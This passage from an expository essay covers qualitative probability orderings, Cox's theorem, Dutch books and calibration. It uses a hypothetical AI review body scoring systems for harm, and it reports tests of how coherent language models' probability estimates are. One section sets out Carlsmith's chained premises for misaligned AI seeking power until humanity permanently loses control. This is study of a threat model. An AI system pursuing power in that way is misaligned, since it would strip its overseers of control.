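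Some orderings fix every probability without a wheel. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example with four states. The first is as likely as the other three together, and those three are equally likely, so the first must have a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. In a second example, the last three states are again equally likely, but the first is as likely as any two of them together. The probabilities must then be 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5, even though the four states can't be divided into two equally likely groups.

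Savage wanted a general condition that would leave only one probability function fitting an ordering. He stated it for preferences between acts. Applied to events, it says that if A is more likely than B, one can divide the possibilities into finitely many parts, each so unlikely that B combined with any one of them is still less likely than A. Coin tosses show why this might be reasonable. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences, so comparing an event with sets of these sequences narrows its probability to a range of width 1/1,024. Each further toss halves that range, and in the limit only one probability is possible.

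The condition can hold only if there are infinitely many states. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* cites critics who think the condition neither describes people plausibly nor is required by reason, and notes that writers usually treat it as a convenient simplification. At some point people can no longer compare events, so their orderings still allow a range of probabilities.

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti took a different route in 1976. They asked for an order of quantities as well as of events. Konek gives the example of a travel agent who expects more travellers to go to Hawaii than to Acapulco without having an estimate for either. The quantities that Suppes and Zanotti use are whole numbers that depend on the state, such as "5 if the first state is true and 0 otherwise". Their conditions are that

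- the order is complete and transitive
- no quantity ranks below zero
- a sure 1 ranks above zero
- adding the same quantity to both sides changes no comparison
- no difference between two quantities is infinitely small.

In the second four-state example, "5 if the first state is true" must rank equal to a sure 2, which fixes the first state's probability at 2/5.

Suppes and Zanotti claimed that an order of events fits exactly one probability function whenever it has an extension to quantities under these conditions. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* corrects this claim with a counterexample. An order like the one for "no catastrophe" and "catastrophe" has many extensions, and each one fixes a different probability. The function is unique when the order has only one possible extension.

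In some of the extensions, "20 if there is a catastrophe" ranks above a sure 1, and in others it ranks below. The review body hoped to derive this comparison, between an expected loss and the cost of a precaution, from its ranking. But the order of the two events doesn't determine the answer, and a person who can already make the comparison doesn't need the theorem.

### The score is still not a probability

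A score can produce an order that fits only one probability function without being a probability itself. This would happen if a program scored every combination of the four states in the first example and each score were the square root of the true probability, as the review body's scores are.

| Proposition | Probability fixed by the order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| Second state | 1/6 | 0.41 |
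| Second or third | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Second, third or fourth | 1/2 | 0.71 |

The scores give the right order, and that order fixes the probabilities in the middle column, but the scores aren't additive. The last three states score 0.41 each, or 1.22 in total, while the proposition that one of them is true scores 0.71. If a bet pays 10 when any of these three states is true, a user who relies on the scores will value it at 7.1 by treating the states as one event, or at 12.2 by treating them as three. Using the probabilities, the value is 5 either way.

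This applies to more than the square root. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves that confidence values must be additive if multiplying them by utilities and adding the products is to give the same result however one divides up the events. The correct procedure is therefore to take the order from the scores, find the probability function that fits it, and calculate with that function instead of the scores.

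This requires scores for combinations of events, or for reference events such as the wheel's. The review body has only one score for each system. If its program could also score "the wheel stops on one of these five sectors" and still rank everything correctly, that score would be about 0.224, and the body would have its cutoff without knowing that squaring a score gives the probability.

### Do the numbers mean more than the order?

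Philosophers disagree about what the probabilities describe once an ordering has fixed them. In 2000 Lyle Zynda pointed out that a person whose choices maximise expected utility also fits a different description. That description replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so that the impossible event gets 1 and the certain event gets 10. Its decision rule subtracts 1 from each number before multiplying it by the stakes.

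For a system with a 0.04 risk of causing a loss of 20, the new number is 1.36. Under the adjusted rule, the expected loss is 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 and the cost of holding is 9, so the decision is to release. Both figures are nine times their usual values of 0.8 and 1. Applying the old rule to the new numbers would give an expected loss of 27.2 against a cost of 10, and the decision would be to hold.

In 2011, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg used such alternatives to question what representation theorems show. Savage's theorem establishes that exactly one probability function fits a person's preferences under the expected-utility rule. It doesn't rule out other kinds of numbers fitting under another rule, or establish that the person's actual confidence consists of those probabilities. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* accepts that the theorem leaves this open, but shows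 that adopting the expected-utility rule fixes the ratios between confidence values.

Zynda's alternative numbers and decision rule lead to the same choices as probabilities and expected utility because he knows the transformation and corrects for it, which the review body can't do.

Many philosophers in this debate are comparativists, who hold that comparisons such as "more confident of A than of B" are basic and that numerical degrees of confidence only summarise them. Meacham and Weisberg object that an ordering can't explain what it means to be twice as confident of one thing as of another.

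The comparativist answer, which Orri Stefánsson has defended, follows the way we measure mass. Elliott explains in *'Ramseyfying' Probabilistic Comparativism* that one object is twice as massive as another if it has the same mass as two duplicates of the other joined together. Likewise, a person is twice as confident of A as of B if they find A exactly as likely as "B or C", where C is as likely as B and cannot be true together with it. In the first four-state example, the person is three times as confident of the first state as of the second, because they find the first exactly as likely as the other three together, and those three equally likely. Zynda's numbers for the first two states are 5.5 and 2.5, a ratio of 2.2. Stefánsson at first allowed such numbers as degrees of belief but later withdrew this view, because their ratios differ from those that the order itself contains.

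The answer works only where there are enough equally likely events to serve as duplicates. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* describes an order of three states in which the first is exactly as likely as the other two together, and the second is more likely than the third. The probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), (1/2, 3/8, 1/8) and (1/2, 2/5, 1/10) all fit this order, but they give the least likely state different weights and so lead to different choices. To give up a gain of 1 in the first state, a person would need a gain in the third of more than 3 under the first set of probabilities, more than 4 under the second, and more than 5 under the last. Even comparisons of conditional confidence don't distinguish the last two sets.

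The paper concludes that the ratios get their meaning at least partly from the role confidence plays in preference. A comparativist can reply that each of these people would also compare the three states with the sectors of a wheel, and that those comparisons would reveal how they differ. The paper allows for such replies but asks for independent reasons to think that everyone has this richer order. A decision maker doesn't have to settle that dispute. If the third state is a catastrophe, the three-state order allows it any probability between 0 and 1/4, and narrowing that range requires either more comparisons or some preferences at unequal stakes.

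A more basic difficulty is that real people's orderings may fit no probability function. In a well-known experiment, many people judged it more likely that a woman was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Elliott considers the standard axioms unrealistically strong for ordinary people, and weakens them to see how much of the analogy with mass still holds. If an ordering contains even one such error, there are no admissible probabilities for calculating expected value until the person corrects it.

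### Comparing two people

An adviser who is 10 percent confident of a catastrophe seems obviously more worried than one who is 5 percent confident. Comparativists have to explain why, because they treat each number as a summary of one person's ordering of propositions, and the two orderings might have nothing in common.

Stefánsson's explanation starts from the assumption that any two rational people are equally confident of whatever each is most confident of, such as a logical truth, and equally confident of whatever each is least confident of. With both ends fixed, we can compare how far below certainty each person places the catastrophe. Elliott, in *What is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, replies that the comparison depends almost entirely on this assumption. He imagines someone who assumes that the whole universe has as much mass as volume, and that an empty object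 does too. By the same steps, this person could conclude that a certain stone has more mass than a certain cloud has volume. That conclusion makes no sense, because mass and volume have no common scale except the one this person assumed.

A comparativist might defend the assumption by pointing to behaviour. People who are certain of something all treat a bet on it as being as good as the prize. Elliott agrees, but says that the same reasoning applies at every level of confidence and makes the order unnecessary. Let a gamble give a person Q if a proposition is true and R if it is false, where they prefer Q to R. He defines their confidence in the proposition as

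(utility of the gamble − utility of R) / (utility of Q − utility of R).

If someone rates R at 50, Q at 250 and the gamble at 60, their confidence is (60 − 50)/(250 − 50), or 0.05. Someone who rates them at 0, 10 and 0.5 on a different scale also has a confidence of 0.05. The units cancel in the ratio, so there is no need to compare the two people's utilities.

This definition relies on the expected-utility rule. Elliott notes that under a theory such as Lara Buchak's, in which people may give extra weight to bad outcomes, one must first correct for the person's attitude to risk. Suppose someone values a gamble as if its probability of success were the square of what they believe. If they place it 5 percent of the way from R to Q, their confidence in success is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224. Numbers read directly from their bets therefore rank propositions in the same order as their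 confidence but don't equal it.

The wheel avoids part of this problem. If both advisers think the sectors equally likely and prefer a prize on five sectors to the same prize on the catastrophe, then each gives the catastrophe a probability below 0.05. Their attitudes to risk make no difference, because people also prefer the likelier way to win a given prize under Buchak's theory. Elliott could still object that this assumes what certainty is for each of them. But each adviser's expected-value calculation needs only how likely that adviser thinks the catastrophe is relative to a certain event, and the wheel bounds that ratio for each adviser separately.

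### What people mean by "confident"

All of this assumes that a person orders propositions by how likely they think they are. Goodman argues in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* that being confident in something, in the ordinary sense of the word, is not the same as thinking it likely. Asking people how confident they are in an answer they have offered seems equivalent to asking how likely they think it is, but in other cases confidence and judged likelihood differ.

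In one of Goodman's examples, Juan thinks it 90 percent likely that he weighs at least 75 kilograms and 90 percent likely that he weighs at most 77. His probability of weighing between 75 and 77 must then be 80 percent. If being confident takes a probability of 85 percent, he is confident of each limit but not of both together, yet saying so sounds contradictory. Goodman develops an account in which anyone who is confident of each of two claims to at least a given degree is confident of their conjunction to at least that degree, though he also shows how to relax this.

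Probability works differently, and the difference grows with the number of claims. If ten claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.35 if they are independent, and can be as low as zero if they are not. Someone who is confident of each step in a long argument for or against a catastrophe may therefore feel confident of the conclusion even when its probability is low.

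Goodman relies on judgements about which sentences sound right, and he reports that speakers disagree about some of them. He also grants that academics often use "confident" to talk about subjective probability. His argument is therefore no objection to ordering events by likelihood, but it does affect how one should ask people for that order. In another of his examples, a coach thinks that Petra will win a race against Quinn and Rita. It is natural to ask how likely the coach thinks Quinn is to win, but odd to ask how confident he is that Quinn will win. Goodman concludes that people have no degree of confidence, in the ordinary sense, in something they think is false. An expert who thinks there will be no catastrophe can still say whether one is more likely than a stop on one of five sectors, but may have no good answer when asked how confident they are that one will happen.

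## What coherent conditioning adds

A ranking of events by likelihood compares them given a single body of information. Risk estimates often also need conditional judgements, such as how likely severe harm is if a system turns out to be unsafe. Enough consistent judgements of this kind can determine probabilities that a ranking leaves open.

The probability of B given A is the part of A's probability that falls on cases where B is also true, divided by all of A's probability:

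p(B given A) = p(A and B) / p(A).

Multiplying both sides by p(A) gives the product rule:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A).

If a system has a 0.4 probability of being unsafe, and an unsafe system has a 0.25 probability of causing severe harm, then the probability of severe harm is 0.1. Under the complement rule, p(A) and p(not A) add up to 1. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) points out that this rule follows from assigning the certain event a probability of 1 and adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events.

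### Comparisons across conditions

Suppose a system will be safe, cause minor harm or cause severe harm, and two reviewers, Ana and Ben, hold these probabilities:

| | Safe | Minor harm | Severe harm | Severe harm, given not safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

Ana and Ben rank every event the same way. From most to least likely, their order is "safe or minor harm", "safe or severe harm", "safe", "minor or severe harm", "minor harm" and "severe harm". But if a test rules out that the system is safe, they disagree about whether severe harm is now more likely than minor harm was before the test. Ana's probability of severe harm is now 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 she gave minor harm before the test, while Ben's is now 0.44, which is more than the 0.25 he gave minor harm.

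The difference affects what they should do next. If a repair costs 6 and prevents a loss of 20 from severe harm, its threshold probability is 0.3. After the test, Ben should pay for the repair and Ana should not, even though they had ranked every pair of events the same way.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from assumptions about conditional scores. He started with a number s(B given A) for how believable B is on the supposition that A is true, and made two main assumptions about it:

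- the score of "A and B" depends only on the score of A and the score of B given A, through some function F
- the score of "not A" depends only on the score of A, through some function S.

For probabilities, F multiplies its two inputs and S subtracts its input from 1. Cox assumed only that F and S are smooth, not that they take these forms.

The derivation begins with three propositions, A, B and C. Let z be the score of A, y the score of B given A, and x the score of C given both. One can score "A and B and C" in two ways. Combining y and z gives the score of "A and B", and then bringing in C gives F(x, F(y, z)). Combining x and y instead gives the score of "B and C" given A, and then bringing in A gives F(F(x, y), z). Both are scores for the same proposition, so they must be equal, which means F is associative.

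Cox then proved that if F is smooth and associative, we can relabel the scores so that F multiplies them. The new scores therefore obey the product rule.

Scores that obey the product rule may still not be probabilities. If a set of scores obeys the rule, so do their squares, because (xy)² = x²y², and so does any other positive power. But the scores can differ from the probabilities only by such a power. Suppose an event with a probability of 1/2 scores 1/4. Two independent events of this kind have a joint probability of 1/4 and must score 1/16, and three have a joint probability of 1/8 and must score 1/64. Each score is the square of the probability. If there are enough events with probabilities in between, the first event's score determines all the others.

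The complement rule then settles which power it is. Suppose that B can be true only if A is, and let y be the relabelled score of A and x that of B. We can score "A but not B" by starting with A and then denying B, which gives y × S(x/y). We can also start by denying B and then affirm A, which gives S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)). The results must agree, and denying a proposition twice must return its original score. The decreasing functions that meet both conditions are those for which

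xᵐ + S(x)ᵐ = 1

for some positive number m. Raising every score to the power m therefore gives numbers that obey both rules.

This lets the review body tell whether the true probability is the square of its program's score or the square root, which it could not tell from the ranking alone. Suppose the program gives a system a score of 0.04 for "harmful" and 0.64 for "safe". The square roots, 0.2 and 0.8, add up to 1, as the probabilities of harm and safety must, while the squares, 0.0016 and 0.41, add up to far less. If squaring were correct, a system that scored 0.04 for harm would have scored 0.999 for safety. So if the program's scores obey the product rule and rank all propositions correctly, the probability of harm is 0.2, the expected loss from release is 4, and the body should hold the system.

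Testing the method requires more than one pair of scores, because any two scores between 0 and 1 fit some power. Scores of 0.25 for harm and 0.25 for safety fit the square root, as the original pair does, but scores of 0.3 and 0.7 do not. A system that produced this last pair as well as the original one could not be obeying the product rule.

Making the scores for harm and safety add up to 1 is also not enough. Many programs do this by dividing each score by the total. Here that gives 0.059 for harm and 0.941 for safety, which satisfy the complement rule even though the probability of harm is 0.2. But if the program treats every proposition this way, its scores violate the product rule. Two independent events with probabilities of 0.5 each get a score of 0.5, while "both happen" gets 0.1 instead of 0.25.

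### Halpern's counterexample

Cox's argument has a gap when there are finitely many states. The proof requires the two ways of scoring "A and B and C" to agree for all numbers x, y and z, but they must agree only for numbers that occur together as the scores of three such steps.

In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that the gap can invalidate the conclusion. His example has twelve states in four groups of three. Each state has a weight, and probabilities within a group are proportional to the weights.

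| Weights in the group | First state, given the first two | First two, given the group | First state, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | 3/19 |

So far these are ordinary probabilities, and in each row the last number is the product of the two before it. Halpern then moves a tiny weight δ from the last group's first state to its second whenever the condition includes the whole of that group. The last entry in the table becomes (3 − δ)/19, and the other entries stay the same.

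The numbers 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 can be grouped in two ways. Combining 3/5 and 5/11 first gives 3/11 by the top row, and combining this with 11/19 gives 3/19. Combining 5/11 and 11/19 first gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with this gives (3 − δ)/19. An associative F would give the same answer both ways. F can fail to be associative in this small world because no single chain of events has all three of these numbers as its steps.

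The altered scores meet conditions at least as strong as Cox's. The scores of an event and its complement sum to 1, the scores of mutually exclusive events add, and a smooth, increasing function F combines scores. Yet no relabelling turns the scores into numbers that obey the product rule.

The same example is also a counterexample to a theorem about conditional orderings that Terrence Fine claimed in 1973. According to the theorem, if someone ranks every "B given A" against every "D given C" and the ranking meets a few natural conditions, then scores that agree with it combine by an associative function. Halpern's scores produce a ranking that meets the conditions, but no such function exists for it, so no probability function fits it. Even a complete set of conditional comparisons can therefore look sensible but be incoherent, like Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's order of 32 events.

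### What repairs the theorem

The mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density condition. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be a chain of events whose steps have scores as close to those numbers as one likes. This condition closes the gap, but only a world with infinitely many states can satisfy it.

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern describes other repairs that work for finite worlds but have drawbacks. One is to assume that, for all numbers, F is associative and the equations for S hold. Cox did assume this about F, which Halpern acknowledges having overlooked. Halpern finds it hard to see the more complicated equation for S as natural, because the only reason to require it for all numbers is that it holds for the scores that occur. Another repair adds irrelevant events, such as coin tosses, until the scores are dense. People must then extend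 their judgements consistently to events they never cared about. The last option is to suppose that one scoring method, with the same F and S, applies to a large family of different finite problems.

That last version suits a program that scores thousands of systems and questions by the same procedure, but it suits a committee's judgements about one future much less well. The repairs that rely on density all rule out scores with finitely many levels, such as those of an expert who only ever says "unlikely", "even" or "likely". They also require a number for every proposition, so nobody can leave two propositions unranked. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) lists further repairs, some for finite domains.

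The counterexample matters little for expected values. Halpern's scores differ from real probabilities by at most δ, which can be as small as one likes, so they would change a decision only very near its threshold. He conjectures that every score meeting Cox's assumptions is close to a relabelled probability, but leaves open what "close" should mean. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade present a more serious case, in which a conjunction gets the lower of its two input scores, a rule far from multiplication. Cox's smoothness condition excludes this rule, but someone who thinks a plan is as strong as its weakest step may well be using it.

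### The sure loss

A more direct argument against using 0.04 and 0.64 as probabilities is that doing so can guarantee a loss. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the system is harmful and another pays 1 if it is safe. Someone who treats the scores as probabilities will sell the tickets for 0.04 and 0.64, collecting 0.68 in total. One of the tickets must pay out, so the seller loses 0.32 whether the system is harmful or safe.

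If the numbers add up to more than 1, the buyer loses instead. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which someone pays 0.6 and 0.5 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1, and so is certain to lose 0.1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a finite list of stated probabilities fits some probability function exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem as a test.

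The program that gives 0.5 to each of two independent events and 0.1 to both happening breaks the product rule, and a user who trusts it will also lose money. The user will sell a ticket on "both" for 0.1 and pay 0.25 for half a ticket on the first event. If that event happens, the half ticket pays 0.5, which the user will spend on a full ticket on the second event. These purchases pay out exactly what the user owes on the "both" ticket, so the user loses 0.15 in every case, the difference between the 0.25 they paid and the 0.1 they received.

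These arguments assume that the person will buy or sell at the stated number, which a review body would never offer to do. But the same flaw distorts the body's own calculations, just as it made the value of a bet depend on how the user divided up the events. If the body weights outcomes by these scores, the certain cost of 1 for holding a system comes to only 0.68. A sure loss shows that the scores need correcting, but not how. Replacing them with their square roots removes the loss on the first pair of tickets, but so does replacing them with 0.059 and 0.941.

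### Updating an order

Someone who makes only comparisons of likelihood can still learn from evidence. In *Comparative Learning*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva (2023) proposes a rule he calls comparative conditionalisation. After learning E, a person should find A at least as likely as B if and only if they previously found "E and A" at least as likely as "E and B".

He gives the example of someone in a windowless room who thinks rain with thunder more likely than sunshine with thunder. If a speaker then announces that it is thundering, it would be very odd for this person to think sunshine more likely than rain.

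Eva argues that people should change a comparison only when the evidence bears on it. Falmouth and Redruth are both in Cornwall, so learning only that Alice is in Cornwall doesn't show where in Cornwall she is, and whichever town seemed more likely before should still seem more likely. Eva proves that his rule is the only one that always respects this principle, given three weak conditions on the order. The person must consider the certain event more likely than the impossible one, and must never consider a claim more likely than something it entails. If they have ruled out that C is true without A, they must not treat A as a further restriction on any case of C.

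The rule needs no conditional judgements, and the person may leave some events unranked. If some set of probability functions represents the order before the person learns the evidence, another set represents it afterwards. Under the rule, Ana and Ben should both still rank minor harm as more likely than severe harm once they know the system is not safe. The rule can't determine whether severe harm is now more likely than minor harm was before the test, because it only compares events given the same information. It also covers only evidence that the person learns with certainty.

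Knowing the order of possibilities after an update doesn't determine their probabilities. In Eva's example, three possibilities have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and someone learns that the most likely one is false. Dividing each remaining probability by their sum gives 2/3 and 1/3, which keeps the ratio at two to one. Raising both by the same amount instead gives 7/12 and 5/12. Eva thinks one could reasonably describe either response as favouring neither possibility, and both leave the same order. But a precaution that gains 1.7 in the less likely case and loses 1 in the other has an expected value of about −0.1 with the first pair of probabilities and 0.125 with the second.

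For anyone who acts on the numbers, the product rule decides between the updates, because only division avoids a sure loss. A person who plans to move the least likely possibility to 5/12 values a bet on it at 1/6 directly, but at 1/2 × 5/12 = 5/24 through the two steps. Someone who knows of the plan can sell them the bet in two steps and buy the direct bet from them, leaving them 1/24 worse off whatever happens.

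### Estimates built as a chain

Many estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, each conditional on the ones before it. The best-known comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists its premises in a table. The first is that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The next two are that there are strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy. The last three are that some of the misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways, that this grows until humanity permanently loses control, and that this loss is an existential catastrophe.

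Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) arrives at about 5 percent. His low and high estimates for the premises give results from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate also varies between 1 and 10 percent with his mood and the considerations on his mind. The estimate covers only misaligned power-seeking, so other routes to catastrophe would add to the total risk.

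Multiplying the steps in a chain magnifies any error they share. Six steps at 0.8 give 0.26, while six at 0.7 give 0.12. The error can be larger if the numbers are scores instead of probabilities. For example, if each step has a true probability of 0.8 and a score of 0.64, its square, each score alone looks like a slightly cautious estimate, but the six scores multiply to 0.07. A precaution that is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1 would then be wrongly rejected, because the true risk is 0.26.

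Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three premises and again got about 5 percent. The agreement is some evidence that his numbers obey the product rule, though he doubts that the exercise removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. It is no evidence that the numbers are probabilities, because the two versions would still agree if every number were the square, or the square root, of his probability. The probability behind the 5 percent would be about 22 percent if the numbers were squares and 0.25 percent if they were square roots.

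Asking for the probability that a step is false would reveal the power, but only if the expert judges it separately. Someone who has already said 64 percent for the step will probably subtract and say 36 percent, as a program does when it forces its scores to add up to 1. A better check is to ask, on different occasions, for the probability of the conclusion, of each step, and of the conclusion if a step fails.

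We can draw some conclusions about chains without knowing the power that relates the score to the probability. If every step of one chain is at least as likely as the matching step of another, the first chain is at least as likely overall. And if the score is some power of the probability, multiplying the scores ranks any two chains correctly, even when neither chain is at least as likely at every step. We could then learn which route to catastrophe is likeliest, but not whether any route's probability passes a threshold.

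### How far people and models break the rules

People break these rules easily. In Tversky and Kahneman's bank teller study, 75 of 88 participants (85 percent) rated a conjunction more likely than one of its parts, according to *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain* (2020). The psychologists had chosen the description to provoke the error, so this rate doesn't show how often people make it elsewhere. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people's reasoning follows probability theory and that random noise in recall causes such errors. When B nearly always comes with A, "A and B" is almost as likely as B alone, so a little noise is enough to reverse the order of the two estimates. The paper reports that the error is more common in such cases.

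Researchers can ask a language model many linked questions without one answer influencing another. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes early tests in which GPT-4's probabilities for combinations such as an event and its complement systematically departed from the rules of probability, in much the same pattern as people's.

The most relevant test for a chain of steps is that of Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who gave seven recent models short sets of records, such as an inspection log or the track record of a news source. He asked in separate conversations for the probability of a claim, the probability of each possible explanation z, and the probability of the claim given each explanation. By the law of total probability, which combines the product rule with addition, these must satisfy

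p(claim) = Σ p(z) × p(claim given z).

Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near an even chance. The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and the best two models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Probabilities that should add up to 1 mostly did.

The large gaps appeared when the claim was a conjunction of linked sub-claims and the evidence was given in words such as "usually". The average gap in that case was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 0.08 and 0.11 on a simpler diagnosis task that was also given in words. An argument like Carlsmith's is also a conjunction of linked claims with mostly verbal evidence. But Potash excluded targets below 0.1 or above 0.9, so his results don't show how coherent models are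 about small probabilities of disaster.

He also separated unstable answers from inconsistent ones by asking some questions in three wordings. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps often stayed on one side of zero for a given question, so asking again would not help.

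Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on a stock's next-day return. They measured the profit that someone betting against a model's answers could guarantee per unit staked. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Buying a third of a ticket on each range and selling a third of a ticket on the combined range earns 0.011 whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 for the most coherent model and 0.199 for the least. Questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the profit, and irrelevant details in the prompt could multiply it tenfold.

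A model's probabilities can satisfy one coherence rule but not another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models violated the conjunction rule on at most 10 percent of English items, but reversed an expected order on about 30 percent of questions that varied the strength of some factor. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the model Jev missed the complement rule by 0.064, compared with 0.122 and 0.293 for two ways of reading probabilities from another model, yet the sum of its probabilities for three exclusive options was 0.14 too high. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast cut one measure of its conjunction errors by 75 percent but raised its errors on negations by 46 percent.

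*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the product rule more closely when they update on new evidence. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate the rule when they answer without reasoning, but that recent reasoning models compute the exact answer when the problem supplies the starting probabilities, and can approximate much harder cases by running code. A model estimating the risk of catastrophe is not given those starting probabilities.

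### Coherent and wrong

Coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Andrews and Sarkar report a rank correlation of 0.91 between them across the 15 models. Within each of Potash's seven models, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Potash notes that part of this is arithmetic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. A large gap is therefore a useful warning of error, but a small gap is only weak evidence of accuracy. In the stock test, for example, guaranteed profits differed by a factor of nearly 100, while the models' average squared errors all lay between 0.197 and 0.216.

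A coherent forecaster can still make absurd forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150 percent. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this person, but the forecasts will be terrible. A reviewer who gives a system probabilities of 0.2 for harm and 0.8 for safety is as coherent as one who gives 0.01 and 0.99, but with a threshold of 0.05 they reach opposite decisions. The same is true of longer arguments. Suppose someone gives each of the six steps in Carlsmith's chain a probability of 0.8, for a product of 0.26. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power don't establish what the conclusion needs. If that persuades the person to lower one step to 0.2, the product falls to 0.07. Both results are coherent, and only evidence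 about AI systems can decide between them.

Making numbers coherent can make them less accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a model's answers to the nearest coherent set. This raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases, where forcing the answers to agree tended to pull them away from the truth.

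Coherent numbers can be wrong even when they rank every system correctly. Suppose that systems fail independently and the review body's program turns each true probability p of harm into

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

then works out the probability of every combination by the ordinary rules. Its numbers are perfectly coherent, and a riskier system always gets a higher one. But a system with a true probability of 0.15 gets 0.03, so the body releases it at an expected loss of 3.

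The program's mistake shows up only in how it ranks combinations. If two systems each have a true probability of 0.5 of being harmful, and a third has 0.3, the program gives the first two 0.5 each, so it correctly puts the probability that both are harmful at 0.25. But it gives the third about 0.16, so it ranks "the third is harmful" below "the first two are both harmful", even though the third being harmful is more likely. If the program had ranked all such combinations correctly, and there had been enough of them, its numbers would have had to be the true probabilities, because no power except 1 preserves both the product rule and the complement rule. But the body doesn't know the true probabilities, so it can't use them to check the ranking. It can only compare the program's numbers with how often systems turn out to be harmful.

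## What calibration guarantees to a decision maker

Comparing a program's numbers with how often systems turn out to be harmful is a test of calibration. A score is calibrated if, for every number q in use, the event happens in a fraction q of the cases with that number:

p(event given a score of q) = q.

If a risk score is calibrated, one in 25 systems with a score of 0.04 will prove harmful. Calibration is a property of a score over a population of cases, and a score can be calibrated for the whole population but not for groups within it. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, imagine 100 released prisoners who all have a score of 0.8 for reoffending. Because 80 of them reoffend, the score is calibrated for the 100 people together. But if 81 of them are men and 80 of those men reoffend, 0.8 is too low for the men and far too high for the other 19 people, none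 of whom reoffend.

### Why trusting a calibrated number is the best policy

Someone who sees only a calibrated score for each case can do no better, on average, than to treat it as the true probability and choose the action with the highest expected value. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) states this result for any costs and any finite set of actions, and Simeone gives a short proof. Applied to the review body, the proof has four steps.

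1. A policy that sees only the number must treat all systems with the same number alike. It could toss a coin between holding and releasing, but that only averages the results of the two actions, so it can't beat the better one.
2. Take all the systems with the number q. Because the score is calibrated, a fraction q of them are harmful. The average payoff of an action on these systems is therefore q times its payoff on a harmful system plus (1 − q) times its payoff on a safe one.
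3. This is exactly the expected value that the body computes when it treats q as a probability. The action with the highest computed value is therefore also the one with the highest average payoff on these systems.
4. The average payoff over all systems is the average over these groups, weighted by their size. No policy can change the sizes, so choosing the best action in each group gives the best total.

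By the third step, the expected value that the body computes is also the average payoff it will get, so it can forecast a policy's average payoff before adopting it. On average, trusting a calibrated number also does at least as well as any other policy the body could follow while seeing only that number, including policies that ignore it, such as holding every system or releasing every system.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains the converse in terms of regret. A person has swap regret if they would have done better by following a rule such as "whenever I released a system, hold it instead". A score is calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts it has swap regret, whatever actions and payoffs they face.

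### Calibration without discrimination

The guarantee compares policies that use the same score, so it is of little use if the score contains little information. Suppose 7 percent of all systems are harmful, and a program gives every system a score of 0.07. The program is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish a harmful system from a safe one.

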